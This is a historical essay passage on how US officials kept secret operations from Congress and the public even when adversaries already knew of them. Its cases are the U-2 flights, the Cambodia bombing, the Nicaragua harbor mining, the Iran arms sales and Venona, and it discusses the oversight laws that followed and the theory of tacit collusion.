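### Who knew at home

CIA director Allen Dulles decided before the flights began that a few members of Congress should know about the project. On February 24, 1956, he described it to Senators Richard Russell and Leverett Saltonstall, the senior members of the Senate Armed Services Committee and its subcommittee on the CIA. On their advice, he later briefed Representatives Clarence Cannon and John Taber of the House Appropriations Committee. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, these four remained the only members of Congress with official knowledge of the project for the next four years. Seven members had known about the atomic bomb in 1944. The CIA did not brief the House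 Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on the CIA about the U-2 until the program's last flight over the Soviet Union had failed.

Eisenhower tightened the secrecy at home after he learned that the Soviets had tracked the planes. The day after the protest note, with his strong approval, his staff secretary told Allen Dulles that nobody was to mention the project outside the executive branch, or to anyone inside it who did not directly need to know. Read literally, the order meant that even the four briefed legislators could not be told that the Soviets had tracked the flights. Inside the CIA, only people in certain posts could see the photographs, and the security office considered the information too sensitive for the agency's own publications. As a result, many analysts never saw information that would have improved their estimates.

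Everyone else got a cover story. Richard Bissell, who ran the project, arranged for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research agency, to present the U-2 as a weather plane. On May 7, 1956, the committee announced that the aircraft would study the jet stream, clouds and cosmic rays at heights of up to 55,000 feet. Not everyone believed it. After a test plane crashed in April 1957, the *Chicago Daily Tribune* ran a headline about the secrecy surrounding the Lockheed U-2 and reported that people called it a "Super Snooper."

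Bissell also had to decide what the government would say if it lost a plane over hostile territory. On June 21, 1956, two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, urged Bissell to drop the weather story in that event. They wanted the United States to admit the flights and explain that it was guarding against surprise attack. Bissell's team set the idea aside for further thought but never returned to it. They prepared statements for several situations, including the capture of a pilot, and all of them used the weather story.

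### Why the flights continued

Eisenhower nearly gave up the program in July 1956. He told Allen Dulles that he had "lost enthusiasm" for it, and that Americans would react drastically if Soviet planes flew over the United States. He also feared that Americans would be shocked to learn that their country had broken international law. Soviet protests were one thing, he said, but "any loss of confidence by our own people would be quite another." The Soviet government had just described the flights to him, so his remarks show that by then he wanted secrecy partly to keep Americans from learning of them.

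Eisenhower stopped the flights over the Soviet Union several times but never canceled the program. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, which persuaded him to allow new flights near the Soviet border. In May 1957 he allowed some deeper flights because Soviet leaders were boasting about their missiles and he had no hard facts to counter them. Bissell had also promised him that new radar-absorbing attachments would hide most flights. The attachments did not work well, and Soviet radar kept tracking the planes.

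The results of the flights made it harder to stop them. During 23 days in August 1957, U-2s flew over the Soviet Union seven times and photographed the missile test range at Tyuratam and the nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. Eisenhower approved each flight himself and sometimes struck out part of a route with a pencil. After a Soviet protest in March 1958, he grounded the planes for 16 months. He continued the program but greatly reduced it, with only six flights deep into Soviet territory after October 1957.

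The flights could continue without secrecy because the plane's altitude protected the pilots. Bissell had expected that protection to last about two years. By March 1960, Air Force experts were warning that a new Soviet missile had a high probability of hitting a U-2 at 70,000 feet if its crew had enough notice. Neither Bissell nor his deputy recommended stopping. On April 9, Soviet radar picked up a U-2 early in its flight, and the plane spent more than six hours over the country. Eisenhower had already approved one more flight, and Moscow's failure to protest made him more willing to go ahead. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, later said that the lack of a protest "was virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie."

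### Why Moscow stopped complaining in public

Soviet officials had protested much more publicly about balloons. In January 1956 the Air Force began Project GENETRIX, releasing 516 balloons with cameras to drift across Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union and China. The cover story, as with the U-2, was weather research. Only 34 balloons brought back useful photographs, and many of the others came down on Soviet territory. The Soviets displayed recovered gasbags, cameras and radio transmitters to the world's press in Moscow. Eisenhower halted the project in February because he had decided that the photographs were not worth the justified irritation the balloons caused.

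The Soviet government had no U-2 wreckage to display until 1960, and after the summer of 1956 it made its known complaints about flights over its territory privately. It sent a secret protest after a U-2 crossed into Soviet Armenia in November 1956. On March 5, 1958, the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, delivered a paper protesting a flight over the Soviet Far East. His government explained in the paper that it "would not like to make this matter public" or take it to the United Nations, because the two sides were discussing a summit meeting.

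The United States replied with another denial. When John Foster Dulles handed Menshikov the reply on March 31, he added that American military personnel had new instructions to keep their aircraft away from Soviet territory, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In April the Soviet embassy rejected the reply and identified the intruder as a "Lockheed U-2." The two governments were now arguing in writing about the aircraft by name, while nearly everyone in Congress either had not heard of it or thought it was a weather plane.

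Later in 1958 the Air Force tried balloons again, and one came down in Poland. The Soviets displayed it in Moscow in October. So within a few months they had publicized a balloon and kept quiet about a U-2. Diplomatic conditions had changed in between, so the summit talks may explain some of the difference. But the balloon was also a trophy, whereas a public complaint about the U-2 would have reminded everyone that Soviet forces could not shoot it down. Orlov, who served on a commission that investigated why the air defenses had failed after the flight of April 9, 1960, describes how sensitive this was. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was indignant because the failure contradicted his public claims about Soviet readiness, and many officers were punished.

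### Debating bombers and missiles without the photographs

At an air show in 1955, ten of the Soviet Union's new heavy bombers, called Bisons, flew past, circled out of sight and flew past again. American observers took them for different planes and reported more than 30. Early in 1956 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, testified to senators that Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s. Members of Congress and the press soon worried about a "bomber gap."

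The flights of July 1956 covered nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and analysts found no Bison bombers there, though the Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100. The White House used this evidence to turn down Air Force requests for extra B-52s. In November the CIA began to issue lower figures for Bison production without giving its source. Some members of Congress reasonably suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more funding, or that the White House had lowered the new ones to limit spending.

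The argument over missiles was fiercer. In the second half of 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first two satellites. In February 1959 Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, told a Senate subcommittee that in the early 1960s the Soviets might have three times as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. Senator Stuart Symington, a critic of the administration, replied that the gap would be even larger. In fact the Soviet program had stalled, and its engineers had not launched an intercontinental missile from Tyuratam for almost nine months.

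McElroy and two colleagues urged Eisenhower that month to allow more flights. McElroy argued that the critics would never believe Allen Dulles's reassurances without proof such as photographs. In January 1960 Dulles, Twining and the new secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, gave the Senate three different figures for the number of missiles the Soviets had deployed. The CIA had based its figures on evidence from the flights, but Dulles could not tell the senators this or show them the photographs, and they questioned him sharply.

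By 1960 the photographs had disproved the bomber gap but had not settled whether there was a missile gap. Analysts had found no deployed intercontinental missiles outside the Tyuratam test range. They had searched mainly along railroads, because the missile was too large to move easily any other way, and a flight in February 1960 had again found nothing. But U-2s had photographed only about 15 percent of Soviet territory in four years. The Air Force still insisted that the Soviets had deployed as many as 100 missiles, while the Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that they had deployed any. The planners of the May 1 flight hoped to photograph suspected missile sites in the north, but the plane did not reach them.

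Pedlow and Welzenbach conclude that the flights showed the Soviets were not running a crash missile program, as Dulles told Congress in May 1960. That was a sound judgment about the program's pace, but it did not establish how many missiles the Soviets had. They also argue that the flights spared the United States a costly arms race by allowing Eisenhower to resist demands for more weapons. He did have better evidence than his critics. But the benefit came from the flights themselves, and hiding them from Congress kept the best reason to stop from the people pressing him for weapons.

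There was a serious case for telling few people, because the planes depended on bases in allied countries and publicity could close them. After the program became public, the Japanese government, facing protests and complaints in the press, asked the United States to remove its U-2s, and the CIA closed its detachment there the next day. This is a good argument against a public announcement but a weaker one against a closed briefing for the senators who were judging the missile estimates. Each extra person briefed would still have added some risk of a leak.

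### The shootdown of May 1, 1960

Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan on May 1 to fly across the Soviet Union from south to north, which no U-2 had done before. Soviet radar picked him up 15 miles before he reached the border. About four and a half hours into the flight, a missile exploded just behind his plane above Sverdlovsk. He parachuted to the ground, where farmers and then officials surrounded him.

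CIA officials assumed that no pilot could survive a crash from that height, so they kept to the weather story. On May 3 NASA, which had succeeded the aeronautics committee, announced that a weather plane was missing in Turkey after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. Khrushchev announced on May 5 that his forces had shot down a spy plane, but deliberately did not mention the pilot. He later wrote that he wanted the Americans to keep telling their story as long as they thought the man was dead. The State Department and NASA repeated the weather story that day. On May 7 Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had admitted to spying.

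The weather story was meant to deceive the Soviet government but had long since stopped doing so, as the Soviets had named the U-2 two years earlier. It could still deceive Americans and foreigners outside the secret, and they learned the truth from Khrushchev. On May 11 Eisenhower took full responsibility for the flight. A summit opened in Paris five days later and broke up after he refused Khrushchev's demand for an apology. The admission that Killian and Land had proposed might not have saved the summit, but it would have spared the government several days of false statements.

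Congress now quickly learned about the program. The CIA's briefing list, *Briefing, F-82 Capitol, 2 P.M., Monday, 9 May 1960* (1960), includes Cannon and Taber, who had known for years, as well as Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Styles Bridges. The last three had been among the seven legislators who knew about the atomic bomb in 1944, but were not among the four whom Dulles had told about the U-2.

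The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then held an inquiry. A CIA file on the inquiry contains released testimony by Gates, Secretary of State Christian Herter and Hugh Dryden of NASA, and a statement marked secret that Allen Dulles gave the committee on May 31. Senators could now ask why the government had taken the risk and who had approved it, but Eisenhower had already agreed on May 7 to end the flights over the Soviet Union. Most members of Congress had learned of the program too late to affect it, which makes it a deep secret by Pozen's test of timing.

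### How long the lag was, and what Moscow still did not know

The dates below treat July 1956 as the start of Soviet knowledge. The Soviet government protested within a week of the first overflight, so it is clear that reports had reached it, whereas in the case of Stalin and the atomic bomb this is a guess.

| Level of knowledge | Soviet government | Russell and Saltonstall | Rest of Congress and the public |
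|---|---|---|---|
| That the flights existed | July 1956 | February 1956, as a plan (about −4 months) | May 1960 (+3 years 10 months) |
| What they were for | July 1956 | February 1956 (about −4 months) | May 1960 (+3 years 10 months) |
| How large the program was | Incomplete count from July 1956 | No clear date | May 1960, in outline |
| How it worked | Aircraft type by April 1958, camera and film from May 1960 | February 1956, in unknown detail | Aircraft type May 1960 (about +2 years) |

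The first two rows measure knowledge, not suspicion. Americans could have suspected the flights from July 1956, when Zarubin spoke to reporters, but they had no way to know whether to believe him or their government. The table omits Cannon and Taber because the date of their briefing is uncertain.

The Soviet count of the flights was probably too low. Orlov writes that radar picked up five U-2 flights over the country between March and October 1957, but the CIA made seven in August alone, so either the radar crews missed some or his figure is incomplete. Soviet intelligence also learned about the aircraft by other means. Pyotr Popov, the CIA's agent in Soviet military intelligence, told the agency that the Russians had gathered a great deal of information about the U-2.

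From radar, the Soviets knew roughly where a plane had been, but not how much detail its camera had recorded or what American analysts had concluded. They learned how good the photographs were in May 1960, when investigators gathered large rolls of film from the fields around Sverdlovsk and developed much of it almost without loss. Until then, if Soviet commanders had known exactly what the camera could see, they could have hidden their bombers and missiles more effectively. This was a good reason to guard the photographs and the reports based on them, but it did not require the government to deny to its own citizens that the flights were taking place.

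## How Congress was misled or bypassed: Cambodia, Nicaragua and the Iran arms sales

Officials hid the atomic bomb and the U-2 from most of Congress mainly by not mentioning them. That became harder when legislators began to ask. In 1973 a Senate committee asked the Pentagon about American bombing in Cambodia, and the Pentagon sent it a false record. Over the next seven years Congress wrote rules to make presidents report secret operations, but Ronald Reagan's administration soon bypassed them in Nicaragua and Iran. The adversary governments already knew about these operations, because American bombs fell on their troops, American mines exploded in their harbors, or they had bought the missiles themselves.

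### The secret bombing of Cambodia, 1969–1970

Cambodia was officially neutral in the Vietnam War, but its ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, let North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces keep bases along the border. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon ordered secret B-52 attacks on these bases, called Operation Menu. *Air War over South Vietnam*, an official Air Force history, counts 3,875 sorties (flights by single aircraft) and more than 100,000 tons of bombs over fourteen months. The Air Force recorded all of these sorties as strikes in South Vietnam. About one in five of the B-52 sorties it listed there in that period had actually hit Cambodia.

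The false entries came from a system of double reporting. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, sent two requests for each mission, one through normal channels for a target in South Vietnam near the border and one over a special link for the real target in Cambodia. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird approved the Cambodian request. Planners on Guam then gave the mission the time and name of the South Vietnamese target and plotted a course that passed close to it. They briefed the crews for a strike in South Vietnam, and only the pilot and navigator of each plane knew for certain that it had crossed the border.

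Radar operators on the ground told the bombers when to release their bombs, so the operators also had to know the real target. Major Hal Knight supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa, near Saigon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017) describes how a courier brought him the Cambodian coordinates in a plain envelope on the afternoon before a mission. After the strike, Knight burned every paper that showed where the bombs had fallen and filled in the report with the coordinates of the South Vietnamese target. A true account went to a few senior officers over secure channels. The routine report gave the correct hours, fuel and bombs, so supply officers could replace what the planes had used without learning where they had flown.

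This system could mislead Congress even if the officials answering its questions were honest, because any total compiled from the routine files would have been false. The Pentagon later explained that people outside the secret "could not perceive a difference between Menu and any other sorties."

### Who knew about Menu

North Vietnam knew about the bombing of Cambodia as soon as it began on March 18, 1969. General Bruce Palmer, a senior Army commander in Vietnam, wrote that the reporting system had "nothing to do with keeping the operations secret from the enemy." Defense Secretary Melvin Laird supported the bombing but wanted it to be public. The secretary of the Air Force did not know about it, even though Air Force planes were dropping the bombs.

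According to the Air Force history, five members of Congress had received information about the raids by the summer of 1969: Senators John Stennis and Richard Russell and Representatives Mendel Rivers, Gerald Ford and Leslie Arends. Russell had also been one of the four legislators who knew about the U-2. Laird told a few other members of the military and appropriations committees. How much any of them understood is less clear. The WPA Film Library's *Impeachment Hearings. House Judiciary Committee, July 30, 1974* shows Representative Elizabeth Holtzman saying that Arends could not remember being told, although he might have been. Rivers had died by then. In another WPA Film Library clip, a speaker says that General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs during the bombing, had testified that Nixon ordered him not to disclose it "to any member of Congress." The White House therefore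 chose which legislators would know.

The press came close to exposing the operation almost immediately. A week after the first attack, United Press International reported that Abrams wanted permission to bomb the Cambodian bases. On May 9, 1969, William Beecher wrote in the *New York Times* that B-52s had already bombed them and that Cambodia had not protested. *Reporter breaks news of secret bombing in Cambodia* recounts that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, contacted the FBI director within hours to ask who had talked to Beecher. The FBI then tapped telephones but caught nobody. Beecher's article made the bombing less secret, since any member of Congress could have read it and asked for a hearing. But officials did not react in public, and other reporters did not pursue the story.

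Nixon then denied the bombing himself. When he announced a ground invasion of Cambodia on April 30, 1970, he told the public that for five years neither the United States nor South Vietnam had moved against the bases. In a February 1971 foreign policy report to Congress, he again described US policy before Sihanouk's fall as one of respecting Cambodian neutrality.

### Knight's letter and the 1973 hearings

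Knight got two bad evaluations for objecting to the false reports, missed a promotion and left the Air Force. In December 1972 he wrote to Senator William Proxmire about the bombing, and Proxmire passed the letter to Harold Hughes of Iowa, who sat on the Armed Services Committee. In March 1973 the committee asked the Pentagon for its records of air operations in Cambodia. The Pentagon's reply listed no B-52 attacks before May 1970.

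On July 12, Hughes used what he knew to question General George Brown, who had come before the committee for confirmation as Air Force chief of staff. Brown had commanded the air force in Vietnam during part of the operation. Hughes asked whether American planes had bombed Cambodia before May 1970. Brown asked for a closed session and said they had. Knight testified about the records, and on July 16 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger admitted the secret raids in writing.

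The VVA Veteran (2023), a veterans' magazine, gives a day-by-day list of the admissions that followed. A Pentagon spokesman acknowledged on July 17 that officers had falsified reports with approval from senior officials in Washington. Two days later the Pentagon conceded that its June report to the committee had left out the secret campaign. Senator Stuart Symington, the committee's acting chairman, said the administration had obtained $145 million for the bombing under "false pretenses." Members had voted for money without knowing its purpose, as they had for the atomic bomb, but this time they had also received records that gave the wrong country for the strikes.

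Nobody accepted responsibility for the false entries. Wheeler said that Nixon had demanded the tightest security and that the military had designed the reporting system without intending to deceive. The committee released a secret memorandum from Wheeler showing that Laird had approved the reporting procedure. The next day, Laird said he had approved "a separate reporting procedure" but no falsification. Kissinger said the White House had neither ordered nor known of the false records.

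Officials defended the secrecy because they believed Sihanouk had privately agreed to the bombing but could not admit it and still claim to be neutral. He had told an American envoy in 1968 that he would "shut my eyes" to attacks on the Viet Cong in places where no Cambodians lived, and he restored diplomatic relations with the United States in July 1969, while the bombing continued. But in a statement read out in the WPA Film Library's *Impeachment Hearings*, he said he had always opposed the bombing and angrily denied any agreement.

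Even if Sihanouk did consent, his consent justifies public silence much better than it justifies false answers to a Senate committee. Brown's closed session showed that officials could tell the committee the truth without making it public. The argument also stopped applying when Sihanouk lost power in March 1970. Holtzman pointed out in 1974 that the deception went on for three years after that.

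On July 30, 1974, the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against a proposed article of impeachment charging Nixon with the concealment. Supporters of the article argued that telling a few selected members, especially ones already committed to the war, was not the same as telling Congress. Opponents replied that telling key members was notice enough, that Nixon had acted as commander in chief to protect American troops, and that earlier presidents had done similar things. Some thought Congress shared the blame because it had gone along with the war. One member said he voted no partly because documents tying Nixon to the concealment were still classified and could not be used in the public debate.

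North Vietnam knew about the bombing of Cambodia and its purpose more than four years before the full Armed Services Committee did. The five legislators learned of it at most a few months after North Vietnam, but this made little difference to oversight because none of them brought the matter before Congress.

### The rules Congress wrote, 1973–1980

The House and Senate each passed bills to limit the president's war powers in the same week that Schlesinger admitted the raids. Congress enacted the final version, the War Powers Resolution, over Nixon's veto in November 1973. A year later, largely in response to news of CIA operations in Chile, Harold Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan sponsored an amendment on covert action. The Senate and House then created their permanent intelligence committees, which had their own cleared staff and could examine secret programs every year.

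| Law | What it requires | Where it allows delay |
|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution (1973) | The president must report in writing to the leaders of both chambers within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities without a declaration of war. | He can dispute that an operation amounts to hostilities. |
| Hughes–Ryan Amendment (1974) | The CIA may not spend money on a covert operation unless the president finds it important to national security and reports its nature and scope to the relevant committees. | The report is due "in a timely fashion," with no deadline. |
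| Intelligence Oversight Act (1980) | Every agency must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed," including about significant operations it expects to carry out. | The president may limit advance notice to the Gang of Eight. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why. |

Hughes–Ryan would not have applied to the Cambodia bombing, because it covered only the CIA. Its main effect was to make the president responsible for the agency's operations. Before 1974 a president could deny knowing about a CIA operation, but afterwards the agency could not legally pay for one without his decision. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes that the amendment also entitled eight committees to reports on these operations, and the CIA complained that this was too many people to trust with a secret.

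The 1980 law met that complaint by cutting the eight committees to two. CIA director Stansfield Turner had told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the administration wanted to drop the Hughes–Ryan requirement but keep its "timely fashion" standard. Congress gave him much of what he wanted. It made advance notice the normal rule but kept the old phrase for operations that began without it. Iran was holding American diplomats hostage at the time, so legislators had a clear example of an operation that a leak could ruin. According to Erwin, Congress intended Gang of Eight notice only for "rare" cases when secrecy was especially important, and it wanted the president to have the leaders' advice before he acted. But the law let the president decide which cases were rare and when notice was timely.

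### The mining of Nicaragua's harbors, 1984

In the early 1980s the CIA was arming the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Both congressional intelligence committees knew this. In early 1984 the agency mined three Nicaraguan ports, using its own Latin American operatives, who worked from a ship offshore. The contras claimed responsibility as a cover story. Edgar Chamorro, one of their spokesmen, later testified that a CIA officer woke him in the night and handed him the announcement to read out.

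The mines hit fishing boats in February and damaged a Soviet tanker on March 20, after which Moscow publicly blamed the United States. The Nicaraguan and Soviet governments therefore knew of the operation and strongly suspected its sponsor, though they may not have known exactly who had laid the mines.

The Senate Intelligence Committee was entitled to advance notice of the mining. CIA director William Casey instead mentioned it on March 8, during a long session about money for the contras. In one sentence he listed the harbors where "magnetic mines have been placed," without saying that the CIA had placed them. He repeated the information on March 13, and again most senators missed its importance. On April 5 the Senate approved another $21 million for the contras. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the CIA's role the next day.

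Barry Goldwater, the committee's Republican chairman, supported the contras and had defended their funding. He wrote to Casey on April 9 that the mining violated international law and was an act of war, and asked how senators could support the president's foreign policy "when we don't know what the hell he is doing." His main complaint was that he had vouched for a program without knowing its most dangerous part. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the committee's vice chairman, announced his resignation from that post after a White House official claimed the committee had been fully briefed. He withdrew it when Casey apologized.

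Casey could point to a transcript showing that he had told the committee twice. His defense had slight merit, since any senator could have asked who placed the mines. The House committee had learned more because it got an answer to its questions in late January. But a committee is not "fully" informed if it has to notice one sentence and then guess who was responsible. The mining also went well beyond the rebel support that senators thought they were paying for, so it was the kind of significant operation that the 1980 law required the agency to report in advance.

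On April 10 the Senate voted 84 to 12 to condemn the use of American money for mining. In June, Casey signed an agreement to give the committee advance notice of important new activities within operations it already knew about. The agreement was more precise than the law, but it was only a promise from the CIA.

### The arms sales to Iran, 1985–1986

The Reagan administration publicly opposed all arms sales to Iran, which it had listed as a sponsor of terrorism. It secretly allowed Israel to send American antitank missiles there in August and September 1985, then supplied missiles directly from early 1986. Reagan hoped to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon by Iranian-backed groups and to gain influence with Iranian moderates. His National Security Council staff ran most of the operation.

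On January 17, 1986, the president signed a finding that authorized the sales and directed Casey not to report them to Congress "until I otherwise direct." Reagan had signed an earlier finding in December 1985 to retroactively approve CIA help with a November shipment, but his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later tore it up. Even the Gang of Eight did not hear about the sales until November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine had exposed them.

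Iran was both the adversary and the buyer. Its officials knew that the deal existed, why the Americans were making it and how many missiles had arrived. In mid-1986 they even produced the manufacturer's price list and complained that the middlemen were overcharging them. Congressional leaders did not hear of the first sale until almost 15 months after Iran received the missiles. Iran apparently did not know that American officials were sending part of the profits to the contras, despite a congressional ban on military aid to them. This diversion became public only on November 25, 1986.

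Administration officials defended the delay by arguing that a leak could get hostages killed and end the talks with Tehran, and they did not trust Congress to keep the secret. They also said such operations needed quick decisions and freedom from outside interference. Jimmy Carter had set a precedent in 1980, when he withheld notice of the secret operation to bring six American diplomats out of Tehran until they were safe. In December 1986 the Justice Department went further and concluded that the words "timely fashion" gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress.

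The House and Senate committees that investigated the affair rejected this in their 1987 report. The majority found that the administration had broken the requirement for timely notice, and it objected to a policy of trusting foreign arms dealers with facts kept from elected leaders. It proposed that the president notify Congress before any covert action began or, in rare cases, within 48 hours of approving it. The Republican minority, led in the House by Dick Cheney, defended the president's constitutional power to withhold notice for longer.

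The hostage argument was the administration's best one, but it fits Carter's case better than Reagan's. Carter's delay would end when the diplomats' escape succeeded or failed. In the Iran sales, each release left other Americans captive, and kidnappers took three more in the autumn of 1986, so the danger to hostages could have justified silence indefinitely. The need for speed might excuse a delay of hours or days, but not ten months after a signed finding. The leak does not show that Congress was untrustworthy either, because people in the Middle East revealed the story before any member had been told. Oliver North, the staff officer who managed the sales, complained to the investigators about leaks from Congress and gave the story of the capture of the *Achille Lauro* hijackers as an example. *Newsweek* then revealed that North had been one of its sources for that story.

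### The 1991 law and its gaps

Congress answered the Iran affair with a new law in 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) sets out the current rules, which include later additions. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened or authorize anything illegal. It must name every government agency that will take a significant part and disclose whether outsiders will be used. These requirements address the retroactive finding of December 1985 and the use of White House staff and private dealers. The president must also give the intelligence committees advance notice of the finding and report significant changes to the operation, which would cover something like the Nicaragua mining.

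In an emergency the president may decide orally, but the law requires him to put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The law sets no such deadline for telling Congress, although the investigators had proposed one. A president who gives no advance notice must still inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. George H. W. Bush had written to the committees in 1989 that he expected to inform them within a few days in such cases, but he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer.

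The Gang of Eight procedure also remains. In a 1991 report, legislators said presidents should use it only for operations of extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life. A later rule requires the president, after 180 days, either to give all members of the intelligence committees access to the finding or to explain why he is still restricting it, so he can keep restricting access as long as he keeps giving reasons. The eight can object in private, but they have no veto and cannot easily rally colleagues who do not know about the operation.

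The rules changed what a president risks by staying silent. Nixon's aides could argue in 1973 that telling five friendly legislators was enough, since no statute said otherwise. A president who did the same with a CIA operation today would break a specific law, and the written finding would show who had approved it. But the committees cannot enforce a deadline on an operation they have not heard of, and the 1991 law sets no penalty for late notice. The law still depends on the president's willingness to follow it, or on someone like Knight telling Congress.

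The armed forces have another way around the covert-action law, which exempts "traditional military activities." The Pentagon uses a related category, "operational preparation of the environment," for secret work in places where it may later fight. Congress has complained that the military overuses this label and so avoids the intelligence committees. A secret bombing campaign like Menu would probably count as a traditional military activity too, so it would fall under the War Powers Resolution and the rules for reporting to the defense committees, not under the covert-action law that Congress strengthened after the Iran arms sales.

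## Why governments keep a secret the rival already knows

Governments often keep a secret even after a rival has learned it. Eisenhower tightened secrecy at home after Moscow protested the U-2 flights.

There are four main explanations. Rival governments may both want to keep a dangerous fact out of public debate. An agency may keep a secret because controlling it brings advantages. Officials may gain something by refusing to confirm what a rival has found out. They may instead be hiding the program from opponents at home. More than one explanation can apply to the same secret, and officials have reason to offer the most respectable one, so it is important to know what evidence would count against each.

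### Keeping a war limited

From late 1950 Soviet pilots fought American airmen over Korea, and neither government told its people. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) describes memos from late 1951 and early 1952 in which American intelligence agencies concluded that a "de facto air war" was going on between the United Nations forces and the Soviet Union. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. The US government kept this secret until it declassified the documents about half a century later.

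Estimates for the whole war are higher. In Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), the political scientist John Schuessler writes that the Soviet Union sent 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly or man anti-aircraft guns. They took part in every major air battle until the spring of 1953, and according to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 aircraft.

The United States discovered this secret Soviet program. Exposing it would have embarrassed Moscow, so Washington's silence is hard to explain as ordinary secrecy. The political scientist Austin Carson calls it tacit collusion, meaning that rivals cooperate, without any agreement, to hide from the public something they both know. He developed the idea in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and the book *Secret Wars* (2018).

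Carson's argument begins with two governments that are fighting but do not want a much larger war. If Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, Congress and the public might have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union. Stalin would then have had to respond or look weak, and each reply could have led to a bigger one. Silence protected both leaders from that pressure and helped them judge each other's intentions. By sending pilots but hiding them, Stalin showed that he cared enough about Korea to fight there but was unwilling to challenge the United States openly.

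Carson took part of this theory from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theater in which people keep up a role in front of an audience and drop it backstage, where only the other performers can see them. In Carson's version, the governments are the performers, their publics are the audience, and the performance is a limited war. Soviet and American pilots could break the limits backstage because their publics did not see them. On this view, an open admission matters even when both governments already know the facts, because it reveals the fighting to their publics.

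Carson found that the theory fitted both the outcome and the leaders' reasoning in 12 of the 16 cases he studied, which came from foreign interventions in the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. German records from the 1930s, for example, show officials tracking the secret Soviet role in Spain and adjusting Germany's role to avoid strengthening calls for action in France and Britain. The older explanations of secrecy cannot easily account for collusion. If governments kept secrets only to gain a military advantage, or to get around a public that did not want to fight, the United States would have had little reason to protect a Soviet secret.

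The reviewers in Goddard's roundtable admired the book but raised several objections. Schuessler asked why a larger war should be so hard to avoid if every major power thinks it would be a disaster. He suspected that the stakes matter more than Carson allows. The great powers could accept losing the wars Carson studied, so they could also accept fighting them in secret, and Schuessler would not expect the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. Carson replied that leaders fear unintended escalation, in which a series of small retaliations gets out of control.

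Jessica Weeks doubted that elected leaders would find secrecy so attractive. A president who hides his response to an enemy looks passive, and if the story leaks, voters may feel that he has evaded the checks on his power. She also noted that Carson argues a government is more likely to keep a rival's secret when other governments are keeping it too, but does not explain why the others do. Carson accepted that leaders' motives are more complicated than his theory assumes, but answered that dictators and democrats had both kept such secrets, so the type of government could not be the real cause.

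A third reviewer, Dan Reiter, warned that states that hide an operation often hide or destroy its records, so historians see an uneven sample. He also pointed out that military needs can rule out secrecy. China could not have driven the United Nations forces back in Korea with an army small enough to conceal, so it sent a huge one and called the soldiers volunteers.

Tacit collusion convincingly explains Washington's silence during the Korean War, but it explains the decades of silence afterward much less well. The fighting stopped in July 1953, which ended the danger that this air war would grow. Silence that lasts long after such a danger has passed counts against the theory and suggests another cause, perhaps only habit.

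The theory also explains more of this secrecy than it justifies. During the 1952 election Americans argued about how to end the war, and about the risk of drawing in the Soviet Union, without knowing that Soviet airmen were already in it. Winter-Levy notes that Carson leaves open how to judge democratic leaders who deceive their public out of a reasonable wish to avoid a wider war. Such a leader could still tell a few legislators in private. Carson suggests that a closed briefing on a secret operation can reassure hawkish legislators that the president is doing more than he appears to be.

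### When an agency owns the secret

An agency that controls a secret decides who may use it, and loses some of that control when it shares the secret. The Venona project, in which the US Army decoded Soviet spy cables, is the best-documented case of an agency keeping a secret its rival had already learned.

The Army began the work in February 1943, using coded telegrams it had been collecting since 1939. Colonel Carter Clarke, who ordered it, worried that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) describes how a Soviet clerk encrypted each message. He first turned the words into numbers with a codebook, then added random digits from a "one-time pad," a booklet of which only the sender and the receiver had copies. Codebreakers can't read such messages if the digits are never reused. But in early 1942 the Soviet printing center duplicated more than 35,000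 pages of digits and bound them into different pads. When analysts found two messages encrypted with the same page, they could compare them, remove the added digits and start to reconstruct the codebook.

On December 20, 1946, the linguist Meredith Gardner read part of a 1944 Soviet telegram that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. American and British analysts eventually read parts of about 2,900 Soviet messages. *Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 2017) counts 349 people in the United States who, according to the messages, had covert relationships with Soviet intelligence.

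Moscow was well informed about the codebreaking. William Weisband, a fluent Russian speaker who advised the codebreakers on language, could go anywhere in the Army's Soviet section. Gardner remembered him watching as the scientists' names emerged. Moynihan dated Weisband's disclosure to 1948, but Benson and Warner think he could have told Moscow by 1947 that the Army was reading KGB messages, though his first reports were probably sketchy. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer spying for the Soviets, arrived in Washington in the autumn of 1949 and regularly received the translations. That October, according to various accounts, Moscow began warning American agents who had dealt with the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs that they might have to flee.

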